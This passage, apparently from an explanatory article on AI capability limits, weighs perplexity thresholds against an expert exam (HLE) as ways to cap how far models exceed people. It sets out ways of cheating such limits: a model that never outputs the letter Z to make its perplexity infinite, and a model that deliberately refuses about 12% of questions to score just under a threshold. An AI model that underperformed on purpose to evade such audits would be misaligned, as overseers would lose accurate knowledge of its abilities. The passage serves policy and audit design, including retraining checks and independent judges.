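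Cheating would be a serious problem for both. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, which makes its perplexity infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. The model would pass any limit and remain almost as useful as before. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but a company could find subtler ones, such as changing the training data or how the model splits words.

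Most work on exam security has assumed that developers want high scores, but under a limit they would want low ones, and an exam would be even easier to cheat in that direction. If the limit were 60% on HLE-Diamond, a model that normally scores 68% could get just under it by refusing 12% of the questions. The usual protections don't help, because private questions can expose a model that has memorised the public ones but not one that deliberately underperforms on both. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden, and the same check could work for an exam.

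According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself also said that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability and that nobody knows how low it can go. Academic exams share the first problem, because knowing about a hummingbird's tendons has no clear connection with being able to break into a computer network. The second is less of a problem for HLE, since the audits of its answer key put the maximum score at roughly 82% to 85%.

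That maximum makes HLE unsuitable for OpenAI's purpose, though. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but every official answer in HLE is something a person already knows. Once models answer all the sound questions correctly, their scores can't show whether they equal a panel of specialists or far exceed it. Perplexity can keep falling past that point, but it has no useful human reference either. In a 2022 experiment, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, so by that measure AI passed human level years before it could do most academic work.

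Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit as a first standard that companies could improve, if a reasonable third party acted as judge. Pachocki's proposal does not include such a judge. A limit based on an expert exam would also need one, with the power to write new questions, check models for deliberate failure and overrule the companies that built them.
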